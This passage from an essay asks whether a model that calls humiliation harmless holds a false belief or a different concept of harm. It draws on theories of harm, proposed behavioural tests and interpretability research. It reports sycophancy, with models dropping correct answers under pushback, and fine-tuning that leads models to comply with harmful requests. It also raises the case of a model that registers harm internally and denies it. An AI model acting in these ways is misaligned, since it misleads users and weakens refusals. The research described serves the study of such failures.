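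The survey finds a similar range of opinion about belief. One cautious view is that models represent the world but may not have beliefs, because their answers change too much with the wording of a question. The humiliation model's answers are consistent, at least about humiliation, but it could still have a narrower concept, or one that no human shares.

### From names to harm

Most arguments that a model's words refer to things are about names such as "Peano" and kinds such as water. Piantadosi and Hill's view applies more easily to "harm", because it isn't limited to things one can point at. But it is also the view that makes it hardest to say whether the humiliation model is mistaken.

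Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss words whose application depends on a comparison. A five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for his age but not for a human being, and they think the speaker's intention usually determines which comparison is meant. "Harm" may work in a similar way. A traveller whose broken leg kept her off a plane that crashed was worse off than before but better off than if she had flown, and a speaker could have either comparison in mind. If a model has no intentions, its sentences about harm might then have no definite meaning, even if its word "harm" had the right history. But they allow that the user's question can sometimes determine how a model's words should be interpreted, and a question about harm will often make the comparison clear.

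Koch extends his argument from names to natural kinds and social kinds such as money. He relies partly on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who thinks externalism can apply wherever there is a relatively objective type. Words for such types would get their reference from examples, as Putnam thought "water" did. For "harm", the examples might include a broken leg, a burnt-down house and a ruined reputation. If these all belong to a single objective type, and humiliation does too, a model that learned the word from people could be wrong about humiliation much as people were once wrong about whales. If the examples have nothing in common except that people call them harmful, "harm" is more like Sawyer's example of "juice", and a model that uses the word more narrowly is wrong only about how other people talk.

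## Whether harm is a concept of the right kind

When Burge's patient thought he had arthritis in his thigh, his doctor could correct him. It is less obvious who could correct someone with a mistaken view of harm. Doctors know whether humiliation tends to cause depression, but their training does not qualify them to say whether an hour of shame with no later effects is a harm. Judges have to decide what counts as harm, but only under a particular law. In *R v Chan-Fook* (1994), the English Court of Appeal held that "actual bodily harm" includes psychiatric illness but not mere emotions such as fear or distress. A judge who applied that rule could still think that distress is harmful in the ordinary sense.

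John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, so what his principle allows depends on what he meant by "harm". But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he never gave a general definition and seems to have assumed that anyone who could read English would understand him. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg offered "broken bones and stolen purses" as clear examples. Most people would accept these, but philosophers disagree about what makes them harms.

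### Rival accounts of harm

Perhaps the simplest idea is that harm makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the counterfactual comparative account,

event *e* harms person *S* if and only if *S* would have been better off had *e* not happened

The theft of a purse is harmful on this account because its owner would have had more money without it.

Other philosophers think harming people means putting them in a bad state, such as pain or illness. This gives a different result for people who lose something but are still very well off. Suppose a billionaire accidentally loses a thousand dollars. Seana Shiffrin, who thinks harm involves a state at odds with the person's will, denies that the loss harms the billionaire. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds this strange. He argues that if a thief had taken the money, the theft would also have wronged the billionaire, but it would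 not have turned a harmless loss into a harmful one.

Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, uses the standard legal view that to harm people is to invade their interests. You have an interest in something if you stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Wanting something, even desperately, is not enough, so a defeat disappoints football fans who have no money on the match but does not harm them. Joseph Raz held instead that to harm people is to diminish their prospects, and in particular their ability to choose among worthwhile options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that pain often leaves a person's options unchanged, and that animals can be harmed although they are not autonomous.

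These accounts can disagree about humiliation. Suppose the pupil whose teacher mocked his stammer is miserable for an hour and then forgets about it. He was in a bad state, and he would have been better off if the teacher had kept quiet. But his prospects haven't changed, and on Feinberg's view he may not have been harmed unless he has a stake in what his classmates think of him. The answer also depends on what counts as being badly off. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one's dignity might be bad for a person even if they don't mind.

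### A withheld gift and an early death

Ben Bradley imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, the counterfactual account implies that his change of mind harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit people does not harm them.

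Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the result. He thinks that the Joker harms Robin a little by preventing him from getting a benefit, much as a thief harms a dying patient by stealing medicine that was on its way to her. Since the Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, Hanna concludes that the change of mind harms Robin too. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they think it is wrong. Someone who thinks that harm requires a bad state can reply that the cases differ, because the patient dies and Robin is fine without the clubs.

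Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think it may be most reasonable to suspend judgment on whether Batman's decision does harm. They analyse harming people as adversely affecting their well-being, and they find it just as unclear whether the decision does that.

In another of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems to harm him, but the counterfactual account implies that it doesn't, because he would have died anyway. Hanna answers that it harms him in one respect but not overall, provided it is no more painful than the cannonball. Rabenberg rejects the counterfactual account because of a similar case, in which Jim breaks someone's arm but Joe would otherwise have torn it off. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by somebody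 else. She thinks a broken nose is a harm even if it was unavoidable, and that what would have happened otherwise matters more to whether anyone is responsible for it.

Distinctions like these may resolve some of the disagreement, but probably not the dispute over the golf clubs. Everyone in that dispute speaks English competently and agrees about what happened to Robin, yet they hold incompatible conceptions of harm. They still seem to share a concept, because they test their accounts against one another's examples, which would be pointless if each were describing a private notion.

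Bradley is more pessimistic. He thinks the notion of harm is too messy for serious ethical theory and should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If he is right, there may be no single property of harmfulness that people can be right or wrong about.

### Rawls, Dworkin and Gallie

Political philosophers have often described such disagreements in terms of a shared concept and rival conceptions. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls observed that people disagree about what is just but can all see the need for principles that assign basic rights and duties and divide the benefits and burdens of cooperation. Each person's favoured principles make up a conception of justice, and the role that these sets of principles share specifies the concept. Lalumera compares the conceptions to different means to the same end. On this version of the distinction,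 unlike Burge's, two people can have different conceptions without either being mistaken.

The concept of harm may have a role of its own. People use it to pick out effects on someone that others have a reason to avoid causing, and that may justify compensation or punishment. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) take Mill's principle to imply that harm to others always counts in favour of coercion, though other reasons may outweigh it. A model that counts only bodily damage as harm would share the concept if it gave bodily damage this role. Bosworth doubts that anything unites rival conceptions, and the role is certainly difficult to describe narrowly enough, because broken promises also give people grounds for complaint, whether or not they harm anyone.

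Ronald Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception of it to interpret the law. He imagined a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he wants the children to avoid whatever really is unfair, even if some of his examples turn out to be wrong. He is appealing to the concept of fairness, not laying down his own conception of it. Developers who tell a model to avoid harm can likewise appeal to the concept or lay down a conception. In the first case, the model may sometimes be right to depart from their examples, but in the second it disobeys them by departing from their conception, even if it is right about harm.

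In later work, Dworkin suggested that people share an abstract idea, such as that courtesy is a matter of respect, and that their conceptions are rival views of what that idea requires. For harm, the shared idea could be the one Johansson and Risberg start from, that harming people somehow involves adversely affecting their well-being.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) is about concepts whose proper use is itself in dispute. People who disagree about whether a picture is a work of art may not agree about what a work of art is, whereas people who disagree about whether it was painted in oils or tempera normally agree about what "oils" means.

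Gallie compares essentially contested concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, to a championship that has no points or official judges and never ends. Each team has its own style, and the champions are the team that plays best. Each team's supporters try to win over the neutral spectators. At any time the largest and loudest group can call its team the champions, but the other groups still call their own teams the true champions.

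Lalumera thinks that the rival supporters do not yet share a concept and are competing over which one to adopt. But Gallie required them to share an original example whose authority they all accept. For harm, the examples could be broken bones and stolen purses, and people would be arguing about how best to extend the word to other cases. The comparison is imperfect because Gallie had in mind words that credit people with an achievement, though people do compete for recognition that they have suffered harm. Bowker and Atkinson (2026) apply Gallie's idea to medical education in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, and consider seeking agreed definitions of such concepts largely a waste of effort. Developers might have no more success with a definition of harm.

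### Moral Twin Earth

If harm is more like justice than like arthritis, we may not be able to find out what "harm" means by looking for the property that governs people's use of the word. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argued for a similar conclusion about moral words in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They were criticising the view that "right" refers to whatever property causally governs its use, much as "water" refers to H2O.

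Suppose that on Earth people's use of "right" ultimately depends on how actions affect everyone's happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, where people are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, it depends on whether actions comply with certain duties. Both peoples use the word to decide what to do and to criticise one another. If "right" worked like "water", visitors from Earth would conclude that the inhabitants were talking about something else, and there would be nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think the visitors would instead see a moral disagreement. If so, the word has the same meaning on both planets, although its use depends on different properties.

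Some externalists accept that the two words refer to different properties and reply that the disagreement is about how to act, which people can argue about even if their words differ in meaning. Others, including Mark van Roojen, suggest that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, so both peoples could be talking about the same property while one of them is badly wrong about it. Janice Dowell doubts that our intuitions about words in an imaginary language are good evidence.

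Harm is not obviously a moral concept. Hanna agrees with Bradley that a falling boulder harms someone in the same way whether or not anybody pushed it. Even so, whether two groups share the concept may depend on how they use the word. Suppose one town calls an event harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been, and a neighbouring town does so only if it puts someone in a bad state. If both towns use the word to decide who deserves compensation, they seem to disagree about who deserves it. But if one town uses it only to fill in hospital records, they seem to mean different things by it.

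If a model's training examples of harm were mostly injuries, bodily damage may determine when it applies the word. But if the model uses the word as we do, to warn people and to say what others owe them, it could still mean harm and be wrong to leave out humiliation. This favours attributing to the model a false belief about harm rather than a different concept.

### What the world settles and what practice settles

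Everyone could be wrong about what gold is, but what counts as juice depends only on what people call juice. Sawyer describes this as a difference in "direction of determination", which is world-to-mind for gold and mind-to-world for juice. Even with gold, though, people cannot be wrong about every sample they point to as gold. So if harm is like gold, we could all have a false theory of harm, but at least some of the things we point to as harms must be harms.

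In Sawyer's view, justice and moral goodness also have a world-to-mind direction, but no other property could pass for them as XYZ passes for water. She therefore treats Horgan and Timmons's argument as one against the possibility of Moral Twin Earth, rather than as a problem for externalism.

Some concepts that depend on practice are more stable than others. The concept of banter changes with the way people talk, while the concept of a Catholic bishop depends on the rules of the Church. Sometimes an institution settles a question only for a limited purpose, as when a court deciding how Jaffa Cakes should be taxed ruled that they were cakes and not biscuits. The ruling in *Chan-Fook* seems to be limited in the same way.

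Harm is not one of Sawyer's examples. The question is whether people could know all about the effects of something and still be wrong about whether it was harmful. Whole communities have thought lead pipes were harmless, but that doesn't answer the question, because they were wrong about lead, just as a whole community could be wrong about whether a drink contained fruit. Imagine a society in which masters humiliate their servants and everyone knows how miserable this makes the servants, but everyone, including the servants, agrees that it does them no harm. Many of us would say that they are mistaken, which suggests that the concept has a world-to-mind direction. It is much harder to believe that there is a hidden fact about whether Robin suffered harm. Perhaps the world determines what counts as harm in the central cases, and practice determines it in the others.

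### Whether the concept has widened

Psychologists now apply many of their terms for bad experiences and behaviour more widely than they did a few decades ago. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) traces this change in the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. These concepts have spread to new kinds of case and to milder ones. The term "bullying", for example, originally referred to children repeatedly mistreating weaker children. Researchers later extended it to adults at work, and some relaxed the requirement of repetition. A manager who reads an employee's mistakes aloud at a staff party, even once, might now count as a bully.

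Haslam's evidence is about these six concepts in psychology, so it bears only indirectly on the everyday word "harm". Still, people who count more things as abuse or trauma will probably count more things as harm.

Haslam describes the changes as shifts in meaning, but on Sawyer's theory a word can change its meaning and still express the same concept. "Bullying" may well express a new concept if researchers simply decided to define it more broadly. But the employee at the party would have been just as miserable in 1960, when nobody called it bullying. If the world determines the concept of harm, and such misery is a harm now, then it was also a harm in 1960, and people's conception of harm has since improved. Their conception may have got worse, though, if they now count mere discomfort as harm. If practice determines the concept, people in 1960 may have had a narrower one and made no mistake.

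It would help to know why people changed their minds. If they began to call humiliation harmful because they learned how long its effects can last, they corrected a belief about humiliation. If they already knew about the effects, we would again have to ask whether the world or practice determines what counts as harm.

### The human concept as a standard for a model

Developers who want a model to have the human concept of harm might mean that it should apply the word as most people now do. But usage changes over time, and human raters already disagree about what is harmful. If the world determines what counts as harm, most people could also be wrong about it, and a model that disagreed with them might be right. Developers could aim for the truth about harm instead, but they can learn it only through human judgements and arguments.

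A more modest standard is to look for answers on which the rival accounts agree. Suppose the pupil with the stammer, instead of forgetting the mockery, dreads school for months, loses friends and stops speaking in class. He has been harmed on all four accounts: he is in a bad state, he would have been better off without the mockery, he has lost things in which he had a stake, and his prospects are worse. Since humiliation sometimes has such effects, the claim that it never harms anyone is false on all four accounts. It is less clear that every humiliation is harmful, because the accounts disagree about the pupil who forgets within an hour.

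The agreement among the four accounts is good evidence about harm but not proof, because all four could share a mistake, just as everyone in 1700 could be wrong about whales. Developers can still use it to treat some answers as errors and leave others open. For the golf clubs, they could accept either Hanna's answer or Bradley's. But a model that counts only bodily damage as harm is wrong even about the stolen purse, if its answers are about harm at all.

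## Behavioural tests that separate a false belief from a different concept

When a model denies that stealing a purse harms its owner, it may have a false belief about harm, or it may be using "harm" to mean bodily injury, in which case its denial is correct. Developers can't tell which from one answer, but they sometimes can from a set of answers, because a false belief and a different concept would produce different patterns.

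Sawyer distinguishes a partial grasp of a concept from a false theory by how well someone sorts cases, whatever definition they give.

Researchers could test a model's concept of harm by first asking about clear cases, such as a broken leg, a stolen purse, and a haircut that the customer liked. They could then ask the model what harm is. Finally, they could ask about disputed cases, such as whether Batman harms Robin by keeping golf clubs he had meant to give him. It would be unfair to mark those answers right or wrong, but the model's reasons are informative. If it answers that Robin lost nothing he already had but would have enjoyed the clubs, it is using the same considerations as the philosophers who disagree about the case.

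| What is wrong with the model | Theft and slander | Definition of harm | Humiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks humiliation has no lasting effects | Harmful | Sound | Harmless, until someone states the effects |
| It has a false theory of harm, but sorts cases well | Harmful | Mentions only bodily damage | Harmful |
| It believes that only bodily damage is harm | Harmless | Mentions only bodily damage | Harmless, and users are wrong to disagree |
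| It means bodily injury by "harm" | Harmless | Mentions only bodily damage | Harmless, but users may be right in their own sense of the word |

A model that believes only bodily damage is harm is very hard to tell from one that uses "harm" to mean bodily injury, since both sort cases the same way and give the same definition. Sawyer's diagnostic doesn't separate them, because it assumes that the thinker has at least part of the concept. Someone who calls armchairs "sofas" might fully grasp some wider concept, and Sawyer says only that an incomplete grasp of "sofa" is the most plausible reading.

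### Stating the missing facts

A false belief about the effects of humiliation is easier to detect, because researchers can state the facts they suspect the model has wrong and see whether its error disappears. Segal tested the sofa theorist in this way by asking about a long seat made purely for sitting on.

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a model says humiliation never harms anyone. Researchers give it ten stories, each stating that humiliation left the victim unable to work or sleep for a year, and ask whether the humiliation harmed the victim. If the model has the ordinary concept of harm and merely underestimated the effects of humiliation, it should answer "harmed" about 90% of the time, since it may still misread the odd story. If it uses "harm" to mean bodily injury, that figure should be only about 20%, perhaps because a year of bad sleep can damage the body.

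Each "harmed" answer is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the model has a false belief as it is if the model has a different concept. Each "not harmed" answer is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely if the model has a different concept. For *k* "harmed" answers out of ten, the ratio in favour of a false belief is

4.5ᵏ / 8¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| "Harmed" answers | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | False belief, by about 2,600 to 1 |
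| 7 of 10 | False belief, by about 73 to 1 |
| 6 of 10 | False belief, by about 2 to 1 |
| 5 of 10 | Different concept, by about 18 to 1 |

Changing a single answer from "harmed" to "not harmed" divides the ratio by 36. Five "not harmed" answers out of ten count heavily against a false belief, because a model with the ordinary concept should give only about one.

The researchers have to combine these ratios with how likely they thought each explanation was beforehand. If they considered a different concept ten times as likely as a false belief, they would still favour a false belief by about 260 to 1 after eight "harmed" answers, but would favour a different concept by about 5 to 1 after six.

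The calculation also assumes that once we know which diagnosis is right, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next. That would be false if the ten stories were five stories, each told twice with different names, and the model always gave both versions the same answer. Eight "harmed" answers would then amount to four out of five, and the ratio would drop from 2,600 to about 51. If all ten stories were versions of one, even ten "harmed" answers would favour a false belief by only 4.5 to 1. It is better to vary the kind of humiliation and its effects, and to ask about each story in a separate conversation.

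Sleeplessness is partly bodily, so a story about a lost job or lost friends would separate the diagnoses better. A model may also answer "harmed" just because the story dwells on someone's terrible year. As a control, some stories could say that the victim forgot the humiliation the same day and lost a year's sleep because of building work next door. A model that still says the humiliation harmed the victim is responding to the misery in the story and not to its cause.

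A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If the model keeps answering "not harmed", it probably wasn't just mistaken about what humiliation does to people. But it could still share our concept of harm and believe that only bodily damage counts.

### Correcting the model

Researchers can also correct a model, as the doctor corrected Burge's arthritis patient, by telling it that harm includes lasting distress and loss. If it says it was wrong about humiliation, and revises its answers about slander and loneliness without further prompting, it probably had the concept of harm all along. If it says its earlier answers were true because it was talking about injuries, it probably has a different concept. If it rejects the correction and argues that everyone else is wrong about harm, it would be more like the sofa theorist, who shares our concept.

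Models may agree with any correction, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models with only pre-training rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. So a model dropping its answer may reveal little about what it believed before.

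Researchers could control for indiscriminate agreement by also offering false corrections, such as that a broken leg isn't a harm because bones heal. If the model accepted nine out of ten true corrections and eight out of ten false ones, its agreement would be almost no evidence that it could tell good corrections from bad. Accepting only one of the false ones would at least show that it could.

The false corrections have to be as persuasive as the true ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer to a model. The most effective included a justification that another model had produced when it made the same mistake, and it reduced performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. A test that paired well-argued true corrections with false ones given without justification would overstate a model's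 ability to tell them apart.

Models also need enough tokens to reason through a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 96 tokens, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise found that models were easier to sway when their original answer was wrong, and that reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones.

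*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for short factual questions, where empty challenges turned correct answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. When a user proposed a different answer, that answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect, and the user's expression of disagreement for very little. The length of the replies might explain some of the conflict with Lee's results, but the kind of question could also matter. Neither study tests a concept like harm, for which the model can't simply recall the right answer.

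Researchers should report the two rates separately, because overall accuracy can hide the difference between them. In one of Lee's experiments, the model OLMo-2 corrected 37% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 13% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell slightly, though by less than the margin of error, because 77% of its answers had been right to begin with and it had more of those to lose. Lee shows that a challenge raises accuracy only when

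initial accuracy < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

where *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. For OLMo-2 in that experiment, the limit was about 74%.

An apology is also poor evidence that a model's belief has changed. In its longer replies to another set of questions, OLMo-2 began by conceding to the user about 80% of the time, yet it kept most of its correct answers. How the model classifies the next case is better evidence.

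### Good definitions and bad judgements

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for models that could define a concept but not use it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then acknowledges that it doesn't rhyme. They named this after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

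Their argument begins with the reason exams work for people. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and also write bad haikus. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Let *f* be the way someone sorts examples of a concept and *g* the correct way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions *S* a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

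*f* = *g* on *S* implies *f* = *g* everywhere

for every *f* that occurs in people. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways people never do, they may answer every question in *S* correctly and still get the concept wrong.

The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example, and failed 40% of those that involved editing one. (The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 represents guessing.) Requiring a model to classify a few examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made its later answers only modestly more reliable.

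These rates are hard to judge without knowing how people would have done. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure human performance. Many students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but fail to identify a Pareto-optimal outcome in a table of payoffs. Some tasks also tested more than the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that was about friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity", and it could understand the technique but leave out the dialogue.

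These models define the concept well but sort examples badly, which is the reverse of the sofa case. By Sawyer's standard, they have at best a partial grasp of the concept. Burge's arthritis patient changed his mind as soon as he heard the definition, but telling these models the definition won't help, because they can already state it.

A model might similarly define harm as a setback to someone's interests, yet deny that mockery harmed a pupil who lost his friends and stopped speaking in class. Researchers could then ask it whether the pupil lost anything he had a stake in. If the model answers no, it may have a false belief about the pupil's interests. If it answers yes but still denies that he was harmed, it is not using its definition to judge the case.

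*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests how this could happen. A model may be well equipped to form a general procedure without forming it, or without relying on it when it should. Such a model might define harm one way and judge cases another, and exams alone would not reveal why. The paper predicts that researchers will go well beyond behavioural tests and look inside models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, tests designed for children or patients may need to be used as carefully as exams.

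### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model with a different concept from ours should apply its own concept consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate query whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, about 32% of the time for GPT-4o, and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini. Much of the pattern in GPT-4o's errors seems to reflect incoherence rather than a stable false belief or a stable different concept.

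Incoherence also affects the stipulation test. If a model contradicts itself a third of the time, we can't expect it to answer "harmed" in 90% of the stories even if it shares our concept, so it makes sense to measure how stable its answers are before running the test.

Later models still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising examples they had deliberately made invalid. The average of the two, 0.78, matches the earlier study's overall figure on that scale, but the comparison is rough because the studies tested different concepts and both included GPT-4o. Mancoridis and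 Hitzig did not repeat the comparison between definitions and applications, so their results don't show whether later models have closed that gap.

Even the consistency scores may be too high. The consistent answer was "yes" in all of the yes-or-no tests, so a model that agreed with everything would have looked perfectly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a bias towards "yes". *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) met the same problem with earlier models. It tested whether a model's knowledge of related facts, such as whether trees grow on mountains, could predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Some of the smaller models said "yes" to almost everything, so the researchers paired each true fact with a false one and gave the two equal weight. A test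 of harm needs the same balance of harmful and harmless cases.

Consistency also does not mean that a model is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their scores with a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes and found that, across models, the more consistent ones tended to repeat more of the mistakes. Within a single model, consistency about a medical concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it. The humiliation model is also consistent, and would be whether it held a false belief about humiliation or had a different concept.

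### How much people differ

To tell whether a model's disagreements with its users are unusual, researchers need human answers to the same questions.

The closest large source of such answers is the set of safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In it, 104 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. They rated the chatbot's final reply safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Safety experts disagreed with the majority of these raters on 34% of the conversations. In most of those, the expert thought the conversation was unsafe and the majority thought it was safe.

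A model that matched the experts on two-thirds of these conversations would do about as well as the majority of ordinary raters. That is a low bar, but raters could call a conversation unsafe for reasons other than harm, such as containing misinformation, taking a political side or promoting a brand. Aroyo and colleagues also note that careless rating or badly designed questions may explain some of the disagreement, even though they had already removed 19 raters for poor work.

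In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked nearly 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when they saw a question again, but two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. From the patterns in the answers, they estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

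The study describes these variants as different concepts, but on Millikan's view they are different conceptions. In a second experiment, people disagreed about whether seals are graceful, but nearly all agreed that they are slippery and have no feathers. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful are surely thinking about the same animal. A model that differed from its users by a similar amount could also share their concept.

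People are also bad at noticing these differences. Whatever the true level of agreement, participants usually expected about two-thirds of other people to give the same answer as they did, even when almost nobody did. Researchers who write a test of harm could easily make the same mistake, so they should check which cases most people agree on. A model is unusual if it denies that a stolen purse is a harm when almost everyone says it is, but we learn very little from its answer about an hour's embarrassment if people are evenly split on that case.

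Researchers could also replace the imaginary percentages in the stipulation test with human answers. They could ask one group whether the humiliation in each story harmed the victim, and another group whether it caused a bodily injury. If the second group said "yes" 20% of the time, as in the example, but the first group only 70% of the time, six "harmed" answers out of ten would favour a false belief by about 36 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Five out of ten would favour a false belief by about 4 to 1, instead of favouring a different concept by 18 to 1.

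## What internal representations of harmfulness show

A model might answer that mocking a pupil harms no one even though its activations represent the scene as harmful. Behavioural tests could miss this because they rely on the model's answers. The closest research on models' internal activity examines whether a model that complies with a dangerous request fails to represent the danger or represents it and complies anyway.

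### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. If a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, the difference could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless requests that models had refused to separate the two.

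The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few tokens that chat software adds after it to mark the start of the model's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that a model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the added tokens, they were more like those for harmless requests it accepted.

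The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction comes from the last of the added tokens. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals can't show how the two directions' effects differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave models a request, such as one to make a cake, and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left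 it at "No".

The result for harmfulness is fairly persuasive. Steering along the harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary conversation but "Certainly" in this test, so it does more than make negative words more likely. The result for refusal is weaker. When the request was to make a bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues think this direction mostly prompts words that express refusal, and "No" is one of them. If so, the steering may be why the model kept saying "No" about the cake, and we can't tell whether its judgement stayed the same.

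Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful instructions, and report that this had "minimal impact on the model's internal belief of harmfulness". The training changed how the models responded to harmful requests, but the models still distinguished those requests from harmless ones.

Refusals can also weaken by accident, when developers train a model further on harmless data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 further-trained versions of eight chat models. They trained probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its later versions. To see how well a probe still separated the two kinds of request, they calculated

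*d*′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) / (spread of the scores)

At the last token of the request, *d*′ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value, even in a version that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last of the added tokens, it fell to a median of 38% in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. A researcher who measured *d*′ only at that token might have concluded that the models were losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

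In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this work from requests to replies. They found that a model can fail to register a request as harmful, then register the harm while writing its reply. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1, the directions for harmfulness in requests, harmfulness in replies, and refusal all lay close to a single line. In the late layers, the two harmfulness directions stayed aligned with each other but were nearly at right angles to refusal. The same structure appeared in five model families.

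HARC is a training method that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together on harmful inputs. In two models, it cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers by a factor of more than four. The training also included explicit refusals, so the link between the directions may not account for all of the reduction. Studying model weights, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that models can largely lose the ability to produce harmful answers and still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

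### A judgement, a concept and a general belief

Zhao and colleagues say that a model believes a request is harmful if the model's activations for that request lie closer to those for typical harmful requests than to those for typical harmless ones. Such a belief is at most a judgement about one request, such as that a request for a bomb could cause harm. The judgement uses the concept of harm but is not the concept itself, which also occurs in other thoughts, such as that harm calls for compensation. The judgement is also not a general belief about harm, such as the belief that humiliation never harms anyone.

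In fact, subtracting the averages might remove the concept altogether. A model needs the concept of harm to judge that a cake is harmless just as much as to judge that a bomb is harmful. Suppose, as a simplification, that its activations contain a part *c* for the concept and a part *j* that is positive for one verdict and negative for the other. The subtraction then gives

(*c* + *j*) − (*c* − *j*) = 2*j*

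and *c* disappears. Real activations are unlikely to be this tidy, but a method that looks for differences between two groups will tend to miss whatever the groups share.

A harmful request also differs from a description of harm. "How can I comfort a pupil whose teacher mocked his stammer?" describes a harm, but answering it is harmless. "Write a speech mocking my pupil's stammer" describes no harm that has happened, but complying could cause one. Even if a direction separated these two requests perfectly, it would not be evidence of whether the model thinks the first pupil was harmed.

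Suppose researchers did find a direction that tracked harm in descriptions, and used it on the model that denies that humiliation is harmful. If the direction were inactive when the model processed the scene with the stammering pupil, the model could have either a false belief about humiliation or a narrower concept of harm, the same two possibilities its answers had already left open. If the direction were active, we would learn that the model classes the scene as harmful and then denies it, perhaps because post-training had rewarded denials. Giving it evidence about humiliation might then be irrelevant.

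### Whether probes respond to meaning or wording

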